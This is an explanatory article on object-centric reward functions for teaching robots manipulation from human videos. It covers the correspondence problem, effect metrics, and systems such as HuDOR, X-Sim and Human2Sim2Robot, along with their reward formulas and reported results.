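# Rewards defined on objects and scene changes: specifying robot tasks independently of the body that performs them

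## What does it mean to define a robot's task by its effect on objects?

An object-centric reward scores a robot by what happens to the objects around it and leaves out some or all information about the body that acts on them. If the task is to set a cup beside a plate, the score rises as the cup nears that spot, and it is the same whether a two-fingered gripper, a five-fingered hand or a suction pad moves the cup. Researchers build such rewards largely because they want robots to learn from videos of people, whose bodies differ from those of robots.

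In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. A *reward function* gives a number to each moment of an attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's *policy* to increase the total on the next attempt. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes, such as camera images and its own joint angles, into actions, such as motor commands. The robot's *embodiment* is the body that carries out those actions, including its shape, joints, hand or gripper, and possible motions.

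An engineer can write a reward function by hand for each task. Another common approach uses no rewards. A person steers the robot by remote control, and a policy learns to give the command recorded with each camera image. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from cameras that people wear, points out that this takes a physical robot, repeated runs and a scene to set up each time, which limits how many demonstrations a laboratory can collect and how varied they are. Videos of people handling things are far easier to get, but they have no action labels. A video of a hand lifting a cup contains no motor commands, and the survey adds that images alone cannot fully determine the forces that the lift needs, so whatever a robot learns from the video has to come from something visible in it.

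### Why copying the demonstrator's motion fails

Copying a demonstrator's joint angles can put a robot's gripper in the wrong place. Suppose the demonstrator and the robot each have an arm that moves in a plane, with a shoulder and an elbow. The demonstrator's upper arm and forearm are 30 cm each, while the robot's are 40 cm and 20 cm. With the upper arm horizontal and the forearm pointing straight up, the demonstrator's hand reaches a cup 30 cm out from the shoulder and 30 cm above it. At the same angles, the robot's gripper is 40 cm out and 20 cm up, about 14 cm from the cup. If the arms have different numbers of joints, some joints on one arm have no counterpart on the other.

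Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, two researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, gave the standard treatment of this difficulty, which they called the correspondence problem. *The Correspondence Problem* (Dautenhahn and Nehaniv, 2002) starts from the idea that any talk of imitation presupposes a mapping between two agents. The mapping seems obvious within a species, where left arm corresponds to left arm and tail to tail, but not between a person and a dolphin. Trained dolphins do imitate people, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* describes tests that matched waving forearms to wiggling pectoral fins and human legs to the dolphin's tail.

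Their formal version is worth having, because an object-centric reward turns out to be one setting of it. Break the demonstrator's behaviour into action sequences t₁, …, tₖ that lead through states y₁, …, yₖ. The imitator looks for actions of its own, s₁, …, sₖ, leading through its own states x₁, …, xₖ, such that the total dissimilarity

Σᵢ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ))

is as small as possible. The candidate mapping has to be consistent, too: from corresponding states, corresponding actions must lead to corresponding states. Nothing in this fixes *d*. If *d* ignores the states, only movements count, and the result is mimicry. If *d* ignores the actions, only the states along the way count, and the result is what students of animal behaviour call emulation. The number *k* sets how finely the two behaviours must agree, and with k = 1 only the end result matters.

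Those choices matter even for very simple bodies. In *Do as I Do*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn simulated flat robot arms of equal total length and had arms with different numbers of joints imitate a three-jointed arm as it folded up. They ignored joint angles and scored only the distance between the two arms' end points. This made the different arms comparable, so they could all learn from the same demonstration. A four-jointed arm did about as well as a three-jointed one, and a two-jointed arm did somewhat worse. When the experimenters scored only the final stage of the fold, one imitator unexpectedly reached the right end point by folding every joint clockwise where the demonstrator had folded counter-clockwise. The score allowed this because it ignored joint angles.

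*VidAct* (2026), a system for learning manipulation from ordinary videos, sorts current methods that use human video by the signal they extract. Some methods train on large collections of human video annotated with hand motion, but still need robot data for fine-tuning. Others reconstruct the path of the hand or wrist and *retarget* it, which means converting it into a motion for a particular robot hand or arm. Object-centric methods take the signal from the object that the person moved.

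One objection to retargeting, which converts a person's hand motion into robot motion, is practical. *Object-centric 3D Motion Field for Robot Learning from Human Videos* (Yin, Yang and Abbeel, 2025) argues that the conversion may have no solution when the robot has fewer fingers than a person. It adds that retargeting methods typically rely on the person in the video using the hand like a gripper and not turning objects within the fingers, which is not how people work. The paper instead treats a video as showing how each object should move, and holds that how a robot produces that motion hardly matters as long as it can. This simpler approach assumes that every robot already has a reliable way of grasping and releasing objects, specific to its own body.

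### The reward as a function of object state

Write *s* for the full state of the scene at one moment: where every object is, how it is turned, every joint angle of the robot, every contact. Let φ be a map that takes *s* and returns only the *object state*, the recorded facts about the objects, such as their positions, orientations and distances from one another. An object-centric reward, in its pure form, is a reward that depends on the scene through φ and through nothing else:

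R(s) = r(φ(s)).

Any two states with the same object state therefore get the same score. If φ records only where the cup is, a cup held firmly 3 cm above the table scores the same as one slipping from two fingertips at that height. The learning problem is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected sum of r(φ(s_t)) over an attempt. A robot's body affects which actions it can take and how the scene responds to them, but neither appears in *r*. Two different robots can therefore share one reward function, though each still has to learn its own policy. The restriction applies only to the reward, so the policy may use joint angles, touch sensors and anything else the robot has.

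A reward computed from the raw image may mostly track the robot, because the arm is often the largest thing that moves in a video of manipulation. *GORDON* (2026), which learns rewards from graphs of objects, plays down the robot in its representation partly because the robot's motion can dominate the change on screen, while the relations between objects often determine how far the task has progressed.

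The designer chooses how much φ keeps. *Vision-based Manipulation from Single Human Video with Open-World Object Graphs* (Zhu, Lim et al., 2026) defines success by relations alone, such as a mug resting on a coaster or a cup tilted to pour into a bowl. The reward is 1 if all the required relations hold and 0 otherwise. The robot works from the video without access to this reward, which is used to grade it. A finer φ keeps exact positions and orientations in every frame. *Graph-Structured Visual Imitation* (Sieb, Xian et al., 2019) keeps the offsets between pairs of objects but also includes the demonstrator's hand and the robot's gripper in the comparison, so its reward still depends partly on the body.

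Three forms of reward recur in this literature, and they differ in what they compare the current object state oₜ = φ(sₜ) with.

An *object-following reward* compares the object's state, oₜ, with a reference for the same moment, o*ₜ, taken from a demonstration or from a predicted motion. The simplest version is −‖oₜ − o*ₜ‖, which is highest when the object's state exactly matches the reference. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, deriving its reward signal from the predicted motion of points on an object.

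A *goal-distance reward* is higher the closer the current scene, oₜ, is to the demonstrated end state, o_goal. Usually a trained network *g* first turns each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image or scene description, and the reward is −‖g(oₜ) − g(o_goal)‖.

A *before-and-after reward* scores how closely the change in object state, from o₀ at the start to the current state, matches the change the task requires.

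Strictly, only the goal-distance reward can be computed from the current object state and a fixed target. Object-following also needs the time, and before-and-after needs the initial object state o₀. Adding the time and o₀ to the object state makes all three rewards fit the definition above, still without depending on the robot's body. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, all three use a *d* that ignores the actions and the bodily part of the state. Object-following makes one comparison per frame, so *k* is large, while a pure goal comparison has *k* = 1.

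### Three meanings of "the same effect"

Whether a robot's effect on objects matches the demonstrated one depends on how the two effects are compared. The 2006 conference paper *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn) defines a family of *effect metrics*, which measure how far one agent's effect on objects differs from another's without reference to the body or movements that caused it. Three of them concern where an object ends up, and laying a dinner table needs all three. The salad bowl goes in the middle of the table, wherever it started (absolute position). Forks and knives go next to the plates (relative position). Repeating one person's finished setting for the next guest means moving each object by the same amount in the same direction (relative displacement).

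A cup and a plate on a straight line are enough to distinguish these. In the demonstration, a person moves the cup from the 10 cm mark to the 40 cm mark, and the plate is at 50 cm. In the robot's scene, the cup starts at 20 cm and the plate is at 80 cm. Where should the robot put the cup?

| What has to match | Calculation | Cup ends at | Error if the robot puts it at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | same mark as in the demonstration | 40 cm | 10 cm |
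| Displacement | 20 + (40 − 10) | 50 cm | 0 cm |
| Relation to the plate | 80 − (50 − 40) | 70 cm | 20 cm |

A robot that puts the cup at 50 cm has therefore done the task perfectly, missed by 10 cm or missed by 20 cm, depending on the rule and not on the robot. If the new scene had matched the old one, with the cup at 10 cm and the plate at 50 cm, all three rules would have sent the cup to 40 cm. Alissandrakis and colleagues find more generally that the displacement metrics coincide when the objects start in the same places, and that otherwise the choice of metric changes the character of the imitation. Testing a reward on one demonstration in its original scene therefore cannot show which rule the reward encodes.

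Other measures are possible, such as the fraction of the gap that the cup closes. In the demonstration the cup closed three quarters of its distance to the plate, from 40 cm down to 10 cm. Closing three quarters of the new 60 cm gap would put it at 65 cm. The relative-position metric, in its original form, also scales with the scene. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, define it for three objects on a table and require the triangle between them to keep its angles but not its size. If the two objects that stay put are twice as far apart in the new scene, the moved object ends twice as far from each. A cup and a single plate on a line form no triangle, so the table above uses the plain offset between them. Orientation can also be matched in more than one way, since a robot can turn a fork through the same angle as the demonstrator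 did or turn it until it points the same way.

The same paper allows a weighted combination of displacement metrics, but combining them does not remove the need to choose. For the cup, the three metrics require moves of 20, 30 and 50 cm. Weighting them equally gives a move of about 33 cm and a final position near 53 cm, which satisfies none of the three.

Their system, JABBERWOCKY, left the choice of metrics to the researchers. A person slid three coloured blocks about a 50 cm square surface, with motion sensors on the blocks and none on the person. The software cut the recording where a block changed direction or orientation sharply, then computed new paths for the blocks that satisfied the metrics from different starting positions. In the reported example, the researchers specified by hand that the red block had to match absolute position, the green one displacement and the blue one relative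 position. The architecture includes a module for deciding what to imitate, but in this version the metrics were not found automatically. The paper suggests repeated demonstrations as one of the remedies. In the cup example, a second video in which the cup starts at 20 cm, the plate stands at 80 cm and the cup ends at 70 cm would rule out both absolute position and displacement.

The resulting block paths did not depend on any particular body, and the researchers passed them to two simulated ones: an arm that can pick up, move and turn blocks, and a set of three small wheeled robots, each representing a block. The wheeled robots could follow the paths but could not match the blocks' orientation along the way, because a vehicle with two driven wheels has to point where it is going. The researchers had to work out the commands for each body separately.

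### Reading object state from a video

JABBERWOCKY got its object state from sensors attached to the blocks. A video contains only pixels, so φ now stands for a chain of vision programs that turns frames into positions. ORION, a system by Zhu and colleagues, recovers object paths this way. It derives the robot's motion directly from those paths, without reinforcement learning, but an object-centric reward needs the same quantities. In one ORION task, a person puts a mug on a coaster in front of a tablet camera.

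The first step is to find the objects. A *detector* draws a rectangle around each one and labels it, which gives its rough position and size in pixels. Detectors used to recognise only the categories in their training data, which often didn't include the objects a demonstrator used. In 2019 Sieb and colleagues therefore trained a new detector for each scene. They cut the objects out of a few images, pasted them in random positions, sizes and rotations to make a large artificial training set, and used it to fine-tune an existing network. ORION needs no training for the scene. It gives sampled frames to GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, which lists the objects that matter to the task and indicates which one the person manipulates. Grounded-SAM, which finds objects from a text description, then uses the names to locate them.

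Along with a rectangle around the mug, Grounded-SAM returns a *segmentation mask*, the exact set of pixels that belong to the mug. The rectangle also contains some of the table, and depth readings from the table don't help locate the mug. Grounded-SAM takes 0.4 seconds per frame on the graphics card that ORION uses, so ORION runs it only on the first frame. It then uses Cutie, a program that carries masks forward through a video, at 0.024 seconds per frame. For a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, this cuts the processing time from two minutes to about seven seconds. Yin and colleagues use SAM2 instead of Cutie, and have to discard any stretch of video in which something hides the object completely.

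Boxes and masks don't reliably show how an object has turned, because a plain round bowl, for example, can spin in place without its outline changing. To capture rotation, the program picks points inside the first mask and follows each from frame to frame, producing a path for each point called a *point track*. ORION does this with CoTracker, which can mark a point as hidden and pick it up again later. Yin and colleagues use its successor, CoTracker3. ORION also uses the tracks to divide the video into stages, since abrupt changes in how the points move tend to occur when a hand grasps or releases an object.

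The tracks are still two-dimensional, so placing a point in space also requires its distance from the camera, Z, and the camera's focal length f and image centre c, both in pixels. The sideways position is then X = (x − c)·Z / f, where x is the point's column in the image, and the same formula with the row gives the height. Z has to come from a depth camera, several cameras or a network that estimates depth from a single image. Yin and colleagues insist on a depth camera because inferring depth from motion in the image magnifies tracking errors. If a point moves straight towards or away from the camera, the distance it covers is roughly its shift in the image multiplied by Z² / (f·X). For an object half a metre away and 4 cm off the camera's axis, with a focal length of 600 pixels, one pixel of tracking error becomes about a centimetre of depth error. The error is larger nearer the axis.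 Depth cameras have errors too, mainly missing and false readings on moving objects, so Yin and colleagues trained a network on 8 million simulated examples to clean up the combined tracking and depth signal. They report less than half the motion error of the most recent earlier method.

*Pose tracking* gives the most compact description, with three numbers per frame for the object's position and three for its orientation. ORION falls back on it when the video has no depth channel. The program FoundationPose searches for the position and orientation at which a three-dimensional model of the mug best matches the image. It needs the mask, a depth estimate and that model. Because nobody has scanned the mug in a found video, ORION uses another program, InstantMesh, to generate the model from the image. Six numbers per frame can describe only rigid objects. A towel has no single pose, so point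 tracks describe it better.

Several cameras can replace the depth sensor. *OCRA* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs objects as 3D point clouds from ordinary colour video shot from multiple viewpoints, using a pretrained reconstruction model called VGGT together with detection and segmentation. Most footage on the internet comes from one camera and has no depth data or scans of the objects in view. *VidAct* criticizes earlier object-centric methods for often assuming that either depth data or object scans are available.

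The robot's scene has a different table from the person's and perhaps a different mug, so the last step is to match each object in the video with one in the robot's scene. ORION runs the same programs on the robot's own camera image. When it has depth, it then finds the plane of the table and rotates everything so that the table is level, because it does not know where the camera stood in the video and "on top of" would otherwise have no fixed meaning. Next, it searches for the shift and rotation that best align the video mug's point cloud with the robot's mug, and does the same for the coaster. The position of the robot's coaster determines where the mug should go, so in the terms of the cup example ORION matches the relation. Over seven tasks filmed with depth, with 15 real-world trials each, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time.

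Sieb and colleagues match at a finer grain, pairing individual points on objects. A camera on the robot's arm films the workspace from many angles, and a network learns to give each physical point the same short list of numbers in every view. The method then matches points on the demonstrator's object to points on the robot's object that have similar lists. The reward requires a one-to-one pairing, so every object or point it compares in the demonstration must have its own partner in the robot's scene.

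Pairing objects by name works as long as the robot's table holds one mug. If it holds two, someone has to decide whether the task concerned a particular mug or any mug. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn similarly ask whether an imitator should pick up the same brush as the demonstrator or just another of the same type. JABBERWOCKY's designers listed the pairing of objects as an open question.

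## How is a robot rewarded for reproducing one demonstrated object motion?

A designer building an object-following reward from one video has to choose whether to compare the offset between two objects, the distance one object has moved, or its full position and orientation. The designer also has to choose when the target moves on to the next moment of the video.

### Offsets between pairs of objects

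In 2019 Sieb and colleagues compared the two scenes through what they called Visual Entity Graphs. Each node of such a graph is something that vision programs can find both in the person's scene and in the robot's: an object, a point on an object, or the hand or gripper. Each edge is the offset in space between two nodes. At every time step the robot pays a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

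C = Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ · ‖(dᵢ − dⱼ) − (rᵢ − rⱼ)‖

The sum runs over pairs of nodes. Node i is at position dᵢ in the demonstration and at rᵢ in the robot's scene at the same step. The switch aᵢⱼ is 1 for edges in use and 0 for the others, and the researchers set the weights wᵢⱼ by hand. As in the cup example, only relative position matters. If the person pushes a block up to a ring, the block-to-ring term is zero when the robot's block has the same offset from the robot's ring as in the demonstration, wherever the robot's ring is.

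At any moment, the *anchor* is the object that is moving or, if the hand is still reaching and nothing has moved yet, the object that will move next. The graph keeps only the edges that join the anchor to the other objects, to the hand or gripper, and to the points on the anchor itself. Without this rule, the robot would be penalized if two objects that nobody touches were laid out differently than in the demonstration, and it could only remove the penalty by rearranging them.

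The rule can still produce conflicting targets because the anchor keeps an edge to every other tracked object. Suppose the scene also contains a cup, and its position relative to the ring differs between the demonstration and the robot's scene. The block then needs one final position to match its demonstrated offset from the ring and another to match its offset from the cup. With equal weights, the two errors have the same sum everywhere on the straight line between those positions, so the cost doesn't favour matching the ring. Sieb and colleagues left learning the weights for each task to future work.

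The cost was tested on Baxter, a robot with two-finger grippers, which had to push a block, stack it on a ring and pour from a can, each from one human demonstration. The robot learned by making a batch of attempts, fitting a simple model of how the scene responded, and using that model to improve the next batch. Two harder versions of the pushing task took eight rounds of eight attempts, or about 13 minutes of robot motion at 12 seconds per attempt.

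For comparison, Sieb and colleagues used a time-contrastive network, which turns a whole image into an embedding of 32 numbers. Training gives similar embeddings to frames close together in time and different embeddings to frames far apart. The cost function is the distance between the embedding of the robot's current image and that of the matching frame in the demonstration. They trained one network per task on ten videos, five of people and five of the robot doing the task.

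| Task | Block | Graph cost | Whole-image embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight push | octagon from the video | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Straight push | smaller square | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking | octagon from the video | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking | smaller square | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking, block already in the gripper | octagon from the video | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last row suggests that the embedding could guide a smooth motion but not a grasp. Plots of the two costs over good and bad attempts support this. The graph cost was zero for a correct attempt, even on a cluttered table, and rose when the robot went wrong, while the embedding cost barely differed between good and bad attempts. Part of the graph's advantage comes from its object and hand detectors, which had already been trained on large labelled image collections, whereas the embedding network was trained on ten videos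 of the task. The sample is also small, with five runs per row.

### Displacement in the image

Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, compared an object only with its own starting position. Their system, HuDOR, controls an arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand. A person does the task once in the robot's workspace while a virtual-reality headset records their fingertip motion. Replaying this motion on the robot mostly fails, so the robot then learns corrections by practising on the real object for up to an hour.

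The reward for that practice comes from point tracks. A program picks out the object from a text prompt such as "orange card" and tracks points on it with CoTracker. At each step, it averages the points' positions and subtracts their average position in the first frame, which gives the object's mean displacement as two numbers in pixels. It does this for both the human video and the robot's attempt, and the reward is the negative of the distance between the two displacements.

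Suppose that at one step the person's object has moved 6 pixels to the right, a displacement of (6, 0), and the robot's object has moved (3, 4). The difference is (3, −4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the reward for that step is −5. The robot's object has moved 5 pixels, nearly as far as the person's 6, but much of that movement was in the wrong direction. Guzey and colleagues call the gap a root mean squared error. Averaging the two squares before taking the root would give about 3.5 instead of 5, but the robot's attempts would rank in the same order.

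Averaging also removes the need to match points between videos. The tracker may place its seventh point on a corner of the card in one video and near the middle in the other. When Guzey and colleagues tried matching points directly, this mismatch made the rewards inconsistent. If a card slides without turning, all of its points move by the same amount, so it doesn't matter which ones the tracker picked.

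However, the average doesn't capture rotation. Suppose the four points are the corners of a square label. If the label makes a quarter turn about its centre, each corner moves to where its neighbour was, so the average position doesn't change and the displacement is (0, 0). If the person's video showed only that turn, a robot that left the label alone would get a reward of zero at every step, which is the highest possible score.

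One of HuDOR's tasks was to open a small music box, which turns the object a lot, so Guzey and colleagues added a rotation term for it. The term is the cross product of each point's current offset from the centre and its offset in the first frame, averaged over the points. For a flat turn by an angle θ, a point ρ pixels from the centre contributes ρ² sin θ, ignoring the sign. The quarter turn of the label now scores 200 instead of 0. But the sine returns to zero at a half turn, so a label turned upside down would still count as unmoved. For the music box they also computed the reward from only the last five frames, which worked better and brings the reward close to a comparison of end states.

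The other three tasks were picking up a piece of bread, sliding a thin card with the thumb to pick it up, and sliding a sheet of paper to the right. Guzey and colleagues compared HuDOR with policies that learned from recorded human motion and never practised. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts or, for the sheet of paper, the distance it moved.

| Method | Bread | Card | Music box | Paper |
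|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1 demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 cm |
| Imitation, 30 demonstrations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 cm |
| Imitation with 3D point clouds | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 cm |
| HuDOR | 8 | 7 | 6 | 17.3 cm |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.64 times over offline imitation, while its abstract reports 4 times over "baselines". The raw counts are more informative, because every offline policy scored zero on two of the four tasks and a ratio to zero is undefined. The comparison also mostly measures the value of practice, since HuDOR got up to an hour of it and the offline policies got none.

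A fairer test of the reward gives every method the same practice and changes only the reward. In this test, Guzey and colleagues report a gain of 2.1 times over common alternatives on three of the tasks. One alternative, which compared whole images through a pretrained network, did about as well as HuDOR on the paper task, where the paper fills much of the image. It failed on the music box, where the camera has to be close and the difference between a human hand and a robot hand takes up much of the image. This supports leaving the body out of the reward when the body dominates the view.

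The learned policies worked on some new objects without retraining. The bread policy picked up a small sculpture but dropped a slippery peg, and the card policy failed on a tissue too thin for the thumb to slide. Because the reward compares displacements in pixels, the human and robot videos must be filmed from the same camera position. Guzey and colleagues list as a limitation that the person must be filmed in the robot's own scene.

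### Full poses in a simulated copy of the scene

An hour of practice on a real robot is feasible for a card, but much longer training is easier in a simulator. *X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia et al., 2025) rebuilds the scene of the human video in simulation. Someone scans each object with a phone app in under a minute and films the surroundings from many angles in under two. Software turns the scans and footage into a photorealistic 3D model. FoundationPose then recovers the position and orientation of every tracked object in each frame of the human video, which must include depth. In the simulator, 1,024 copies of the robot practise in parallel.

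Dan and colleagues reduce the object's path to a series of waypoints, each a position and an orientation. Leaving out an approach term and a few small bonuses, the reward at each step is

r = (1 − tanh(α · d_pos)) + (1 − tanh(β · d_rot)) + 2k

Here d_pos is the object's distance from the current waypoint, d_rot is the angle between its orientation and the waypoint's, and k is the number of the current waypoint. Since tanh is 0 at zero and approaches 1 for large values, each bracket is 1 when the object matches the waypoint exactly and close to 0 when it is far off. The scaling factors α and β come automatically from the demonstration. When the object gets close enough to a waypoint, the target changes to the next one.

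The term 2k keeps the reward from falling when the target changes. Suppose the object is almost at waypoint 3, so the brackets add up to nearly 2 and the total is nearly 8. The target then moves to waypoint 4, which is some distance away, and the brackets might drop to 0.5. Without 2k, the robot would lose about 1.5 points per step, and it could do better by holding the object just short of waypoint 3. With 2k, the total rises to 8.5. The brackets can never drop by more than 2, and 2k rises by 2 at each waypoint, so reaching a waypoint never lowers the reward.

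The policy that learns from this reward receives exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot doesn't have. Dan and colleagues therefore run the trained policy in simulation, keep 500 successful attempts per task, and render them as images with varied viewpoints and lighting. A second policy learns to produce the same actions from the images alone, a kind of transfer called *distillation*. An optional last step uses ten attempts on the real robot, successful or not. The simulator replays the same motions, and the image policy learns to give each real image and its simulated counterpart similar embeddings. This step added 8% to task progress on average and 13% on the hardest task.

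The experiments used a seven-joint Franka arm and five tasks: moving a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, placing a shoe on a rack, sliding a letter "I" next to a letter "A", and hanging a mug on a holder by its handle. Each method had ten attempts per task and earned partial credit for completing stages such as reaching the object, grasping it and putting it where it belongs. Dan and colleagues report an average gain in task progress of about 30% over earlier methods.

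A separate experiment with the mustard bottle compared success rates against the time spent collecting data. The bottle could start anywhere in a much wider area, which an ordinary imitation policy can only handle if its demonstrations cover that area. X-Sim reached 90% success with one minute of human video (about three videos at 20 seconds each), while the imitation policy reached 70% with ten minutes of robot demonstrations (about ten at 60 seconds each). X-Sim's one minute doesn't include the scans, which take a person a few more minutes, or the computing time for training in simulation.

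X-Sim can't use most existing video because it needs a scan of the scene and a 3D model of each object. It tracks object poses, which requires those models and limits it to rigid objects, so drawers and doors would need further work. Mass, friction and stiffness stay at the simulator's default values, so a heavy, slippery bottle would behave like an ordinary one in simulation. The reward would still be correct, but the robot could learn a grip that fails on the real bottle.

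### Does the robot need the whole path, or only the end?

Human2Sim2Robot works much like X-Sim but controls a multi-fingered hand. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one human video with depth per task, an Allegro hand on a Kuka arm, and a reward for matching the pose of a single object to its pose in the video. To measure the pose error, the method attaches three imaginary points to the object, one along each of its axes, 20 cm from its origin. The error d is the sum of the distances between the points' actual positions and their target positions from the video, and the reward is exp(−10·d), with d in metres.

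If the object is 2 cm from where it should be, all three points are off by 2 cm, so d = 0.06 and the reward is about 0.55. If the object is in the right place but turned 10 degrees about one of its axes, the point on that axis doesn't move and the other two are each off by about 3.5 cm, so d = 0.07 and the reward is about 0.50. The three points thus put position and orientation errors on a single scale, and placing the points further out gives orientation more weight. For a round object, whose spin about its axis doesn't matter, Lum and colleagues drop the points that the spin would move.

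X-Sim moves to the next target only after the object reaches the current one. Here the target advances with time, so a robot that pauses falls behind the video and loses reward until it catches up.

A simulation experiment by Lum and colleagues shows why it can matter to reward the entire path. The robot had to take a plate lying flat on a table and stand it in a dish rack. The plate is too large for the robot to grasp where it lies, so the person in the video first tips it up against a box and then lifts it. The robot learned the task when the reference was the full path, but not when it was only the final pose or a straight interpolation from the first pose to the last. Both of those rewards favoured moving the plate directly towards the rack, and the robot got stuck trying to pick it up. To learn to tip the plate against the box, it would have had to accept a low reward for a long time.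 A reference made of a few widely spaced poses did work, but the robot learned more slowly and moved jerkily because the target jumped.

These rewards do not refer to the person's hand, but the plate's path still encodes part of the person's strategy, since a plate that tips up beside a box before it rises has to be pushed against the box. The robot carried out this strategy with different finger movements. The person lifted the edge with the ring and little fingers, while the larger Allegro hand used its ring finger and then clamped the plate between its middle and index fingers. This evidence comes from a single task with three training runs per reward. If the object can travel straight to its goal, a reward for the final pose may well be enough.

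What the robot learns also depends on which kind of match the reward requires. In the earlier cup example, the demonstrated cup moves from 10 cm to 40 cm, with a plate at 50 cm. The robot's cup starts at 20 cm, with its plate at 80 cm. If each formula applies unchanged to the robot's scene, the four rewards give three different target positions for the cup.

| Method | What the reward compares | Target advances | Cup ends at |
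|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Entity Graphs (Sieb and colleagues) | offsets from the moving object to the others | with the clock | 70 cm |
| HuDOR (Guzey and colleagues) | mean displacement in the image | with the clock | 50 cm |
| X-Sim (Dan and colleagues) | position and orientation | on arrival | 40 cm |
| Human2Sim2Robot (Lum and colleagues) | position and orientation | with the clock | 40 cm |

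X-Sim and Human2Sim2Robot both vary the object's starting position during training, the latter by up to 10 cm along each axis. This teaches the robot to handle a cup that starts in a different place than in the video, but not to adjust to a plate that has moved, because the target poses stay the same as in the video.

### Is following the object better than copying the hand?

The usual alternative is to retarget the person's hand motion to the robot. Dan et al. and Lum et al. each compared their object-following system with this approach, and both systems performed clearly better.

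Dan and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, a policy learned to imitate human videos in which a black mask covered the hand, and a similar mask covered the robot's arm at run time. The policy could find the object but rarely got further, because the masked human and robot images still looked too different. The second version recorded the hand's path relative to the object and moved the gripper along the same path. It did well on the kitchen tasks, where a person and a robot move in similar ways, but failed on the tabletop tasks, where the robot couldn't reproduce the human motion. The gains of more than 30% came in these mismatched cases.

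Lum and colleagues ran seven tasks on the real robot, with ten attempts each. Their policies outperformed a plain replay of the retargeted motion by 67%, a replay shifted to the object's new starting position by 55%, and an imitation policy trained on 30 shifted replays by 68%.

These margins don't isolate the effect of the reward. Lum and colleagues give three reasons why the shifted replay failed: errors in estimating the hand's pose, differences between the human and robot hands, and the replay's inability to react when something goes wrong. A policy trained in simulation with random pushes on the object avoids the first and third problems whatever its reward measures, so the 55% reflects much more than the choice between rewarding object motion and rewarding hand motion.

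In a narrower experiment, Lum and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning and changed only the reward, adding to the object-following reward a term for following the person's fingertips. The task was again the plate and the rack in simulation. The robot learned more slowly because it worked on matching the fingers first, but in the end it did about as well as without the term. Tracking the hand throughout the video was therefore unnecessary on that task. Any benefit from the person's hand came from one frame just before contact, which set the robot's starting pose.

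HuDOR's approach, in which the robot learns corrections to a retargeted motion, did much worse when Lum and colleagues tried a version of it. The quality of the hand data probably explains part of the difference. HuDOR got fingertip positions from a headset, while Lum and colleagues estimated the hand from a single camera, using a program whose depth errors could reach 20 to 30 cm. They corrected these errors with depth readings, but the correction was less reliable when the object hid the fingers.

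### The 40-point gap on Letter Arrange

Dan and colleagues also compared X-Sim with Human2Sim2Robot. On Letter Arrange, the task with the "I" and the "A", average task progress was 83.3% for X-Sim and 43.3% for Human2Sim2Robot. Both systems reward the robot for moving an object through the poses in a human video, so this gap doesn't show that X-Sim has the better reward. The systems differ in what the policy receives when it runs on the real robot.

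The Human2Sim2Robot policy receives the object's position and orientation (its pose), which FoundationPose estimates from the camera 30 times a second. In simulation, the policy trained on poses with only a little noise. On the real robot, a hand can hide the object or the depth reading can be wrong, and the estimated pose may then be unlike any in training. Dan and colleagues attribute the low score to this mismatch. X-Sim's final policy uses the camera image directly and needs no tracker.

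The figures come from one task, and X-Sim's own developers ran the comparison. With ten attempts of three stages each, 83.3% is 25 stages out of 30 and 43.3% is 13. Lum and colleagues say that using poses makes training faster and that a change of background or a stray object doesn't affect the policy. They also acknowledge that their tracker has difficulty with symmetric and shiny objects, and for shiny ones they suggest distilling into an image policy, as X-Sim does.

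Learning from images can make a robot sensitive to camera angle. When Dan and colleagues trained X-Sim on images from the side and tested it from the front, task progress fell from 83.3% to 23.3%. Training on both views raised front-view progress to 80%, and the simulator can easily generate extra views.

### One policy for many demonstrations

All four systems need new training for each new video. For Human2Sim2Robot, this takes 5 to 24 hours on one graphics card and covers about a year of simulated experience. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026), by lead developers of X-Sim and Human2Sim2Robot, avoids this retraining. It trains one policy in simulation on thousands of random goals, using made-up tools that consist of a handle and a head of varying size and weight. It uses a human video only after training, when it extracts the tool's path at three poses per second and gives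 the policy each pose in turn as its next goal.

The main part of the reward pays only for new progress:

r_goal = max(d* − d, 0) + B · [d < ε]

Here d is the tool's current distance from the goal, d* is the smallest distance so far, and B is a large bonus for coming within ε of the goal. If the closest approach so far is 10 cm and the tool moves to 8 cm, the robot earns 2. If the tool then drifts back to 9 cm and returns to 8, the robot earns nothing. It earns 1 more when the tool reaches 7 cm. Holding the tool near the goal earns no reward, so X-Sim's waypoint bonus is unnecessary here. This reward applies only once the robot has grasped the tool, and a separate term rewards the grasp.

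This single policy followed the paths in the human videos on 24 real tasks with 12 tools, from markers to hammers, without training on those tools. It outperformed retargeting and fixed-grasp methods by 37% in average task progress and matched policies trained for one tool and one task. The demonstration can therefore serve as an instruction to a policy already trained to move objects along a path, and no longer has to be part of the reward.

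SimToolReal's policy also relies on live tracking of the tool's pose, the input that Dan and colleagues blamed for the low score on Letter Arrange. But SimToolReal's training included noise and delays in the pose estimates and random forces on the tool. This suggests a policy can work from estimated poses if it has trained on realistic errors, though nobody has compared the two systems on the same task.

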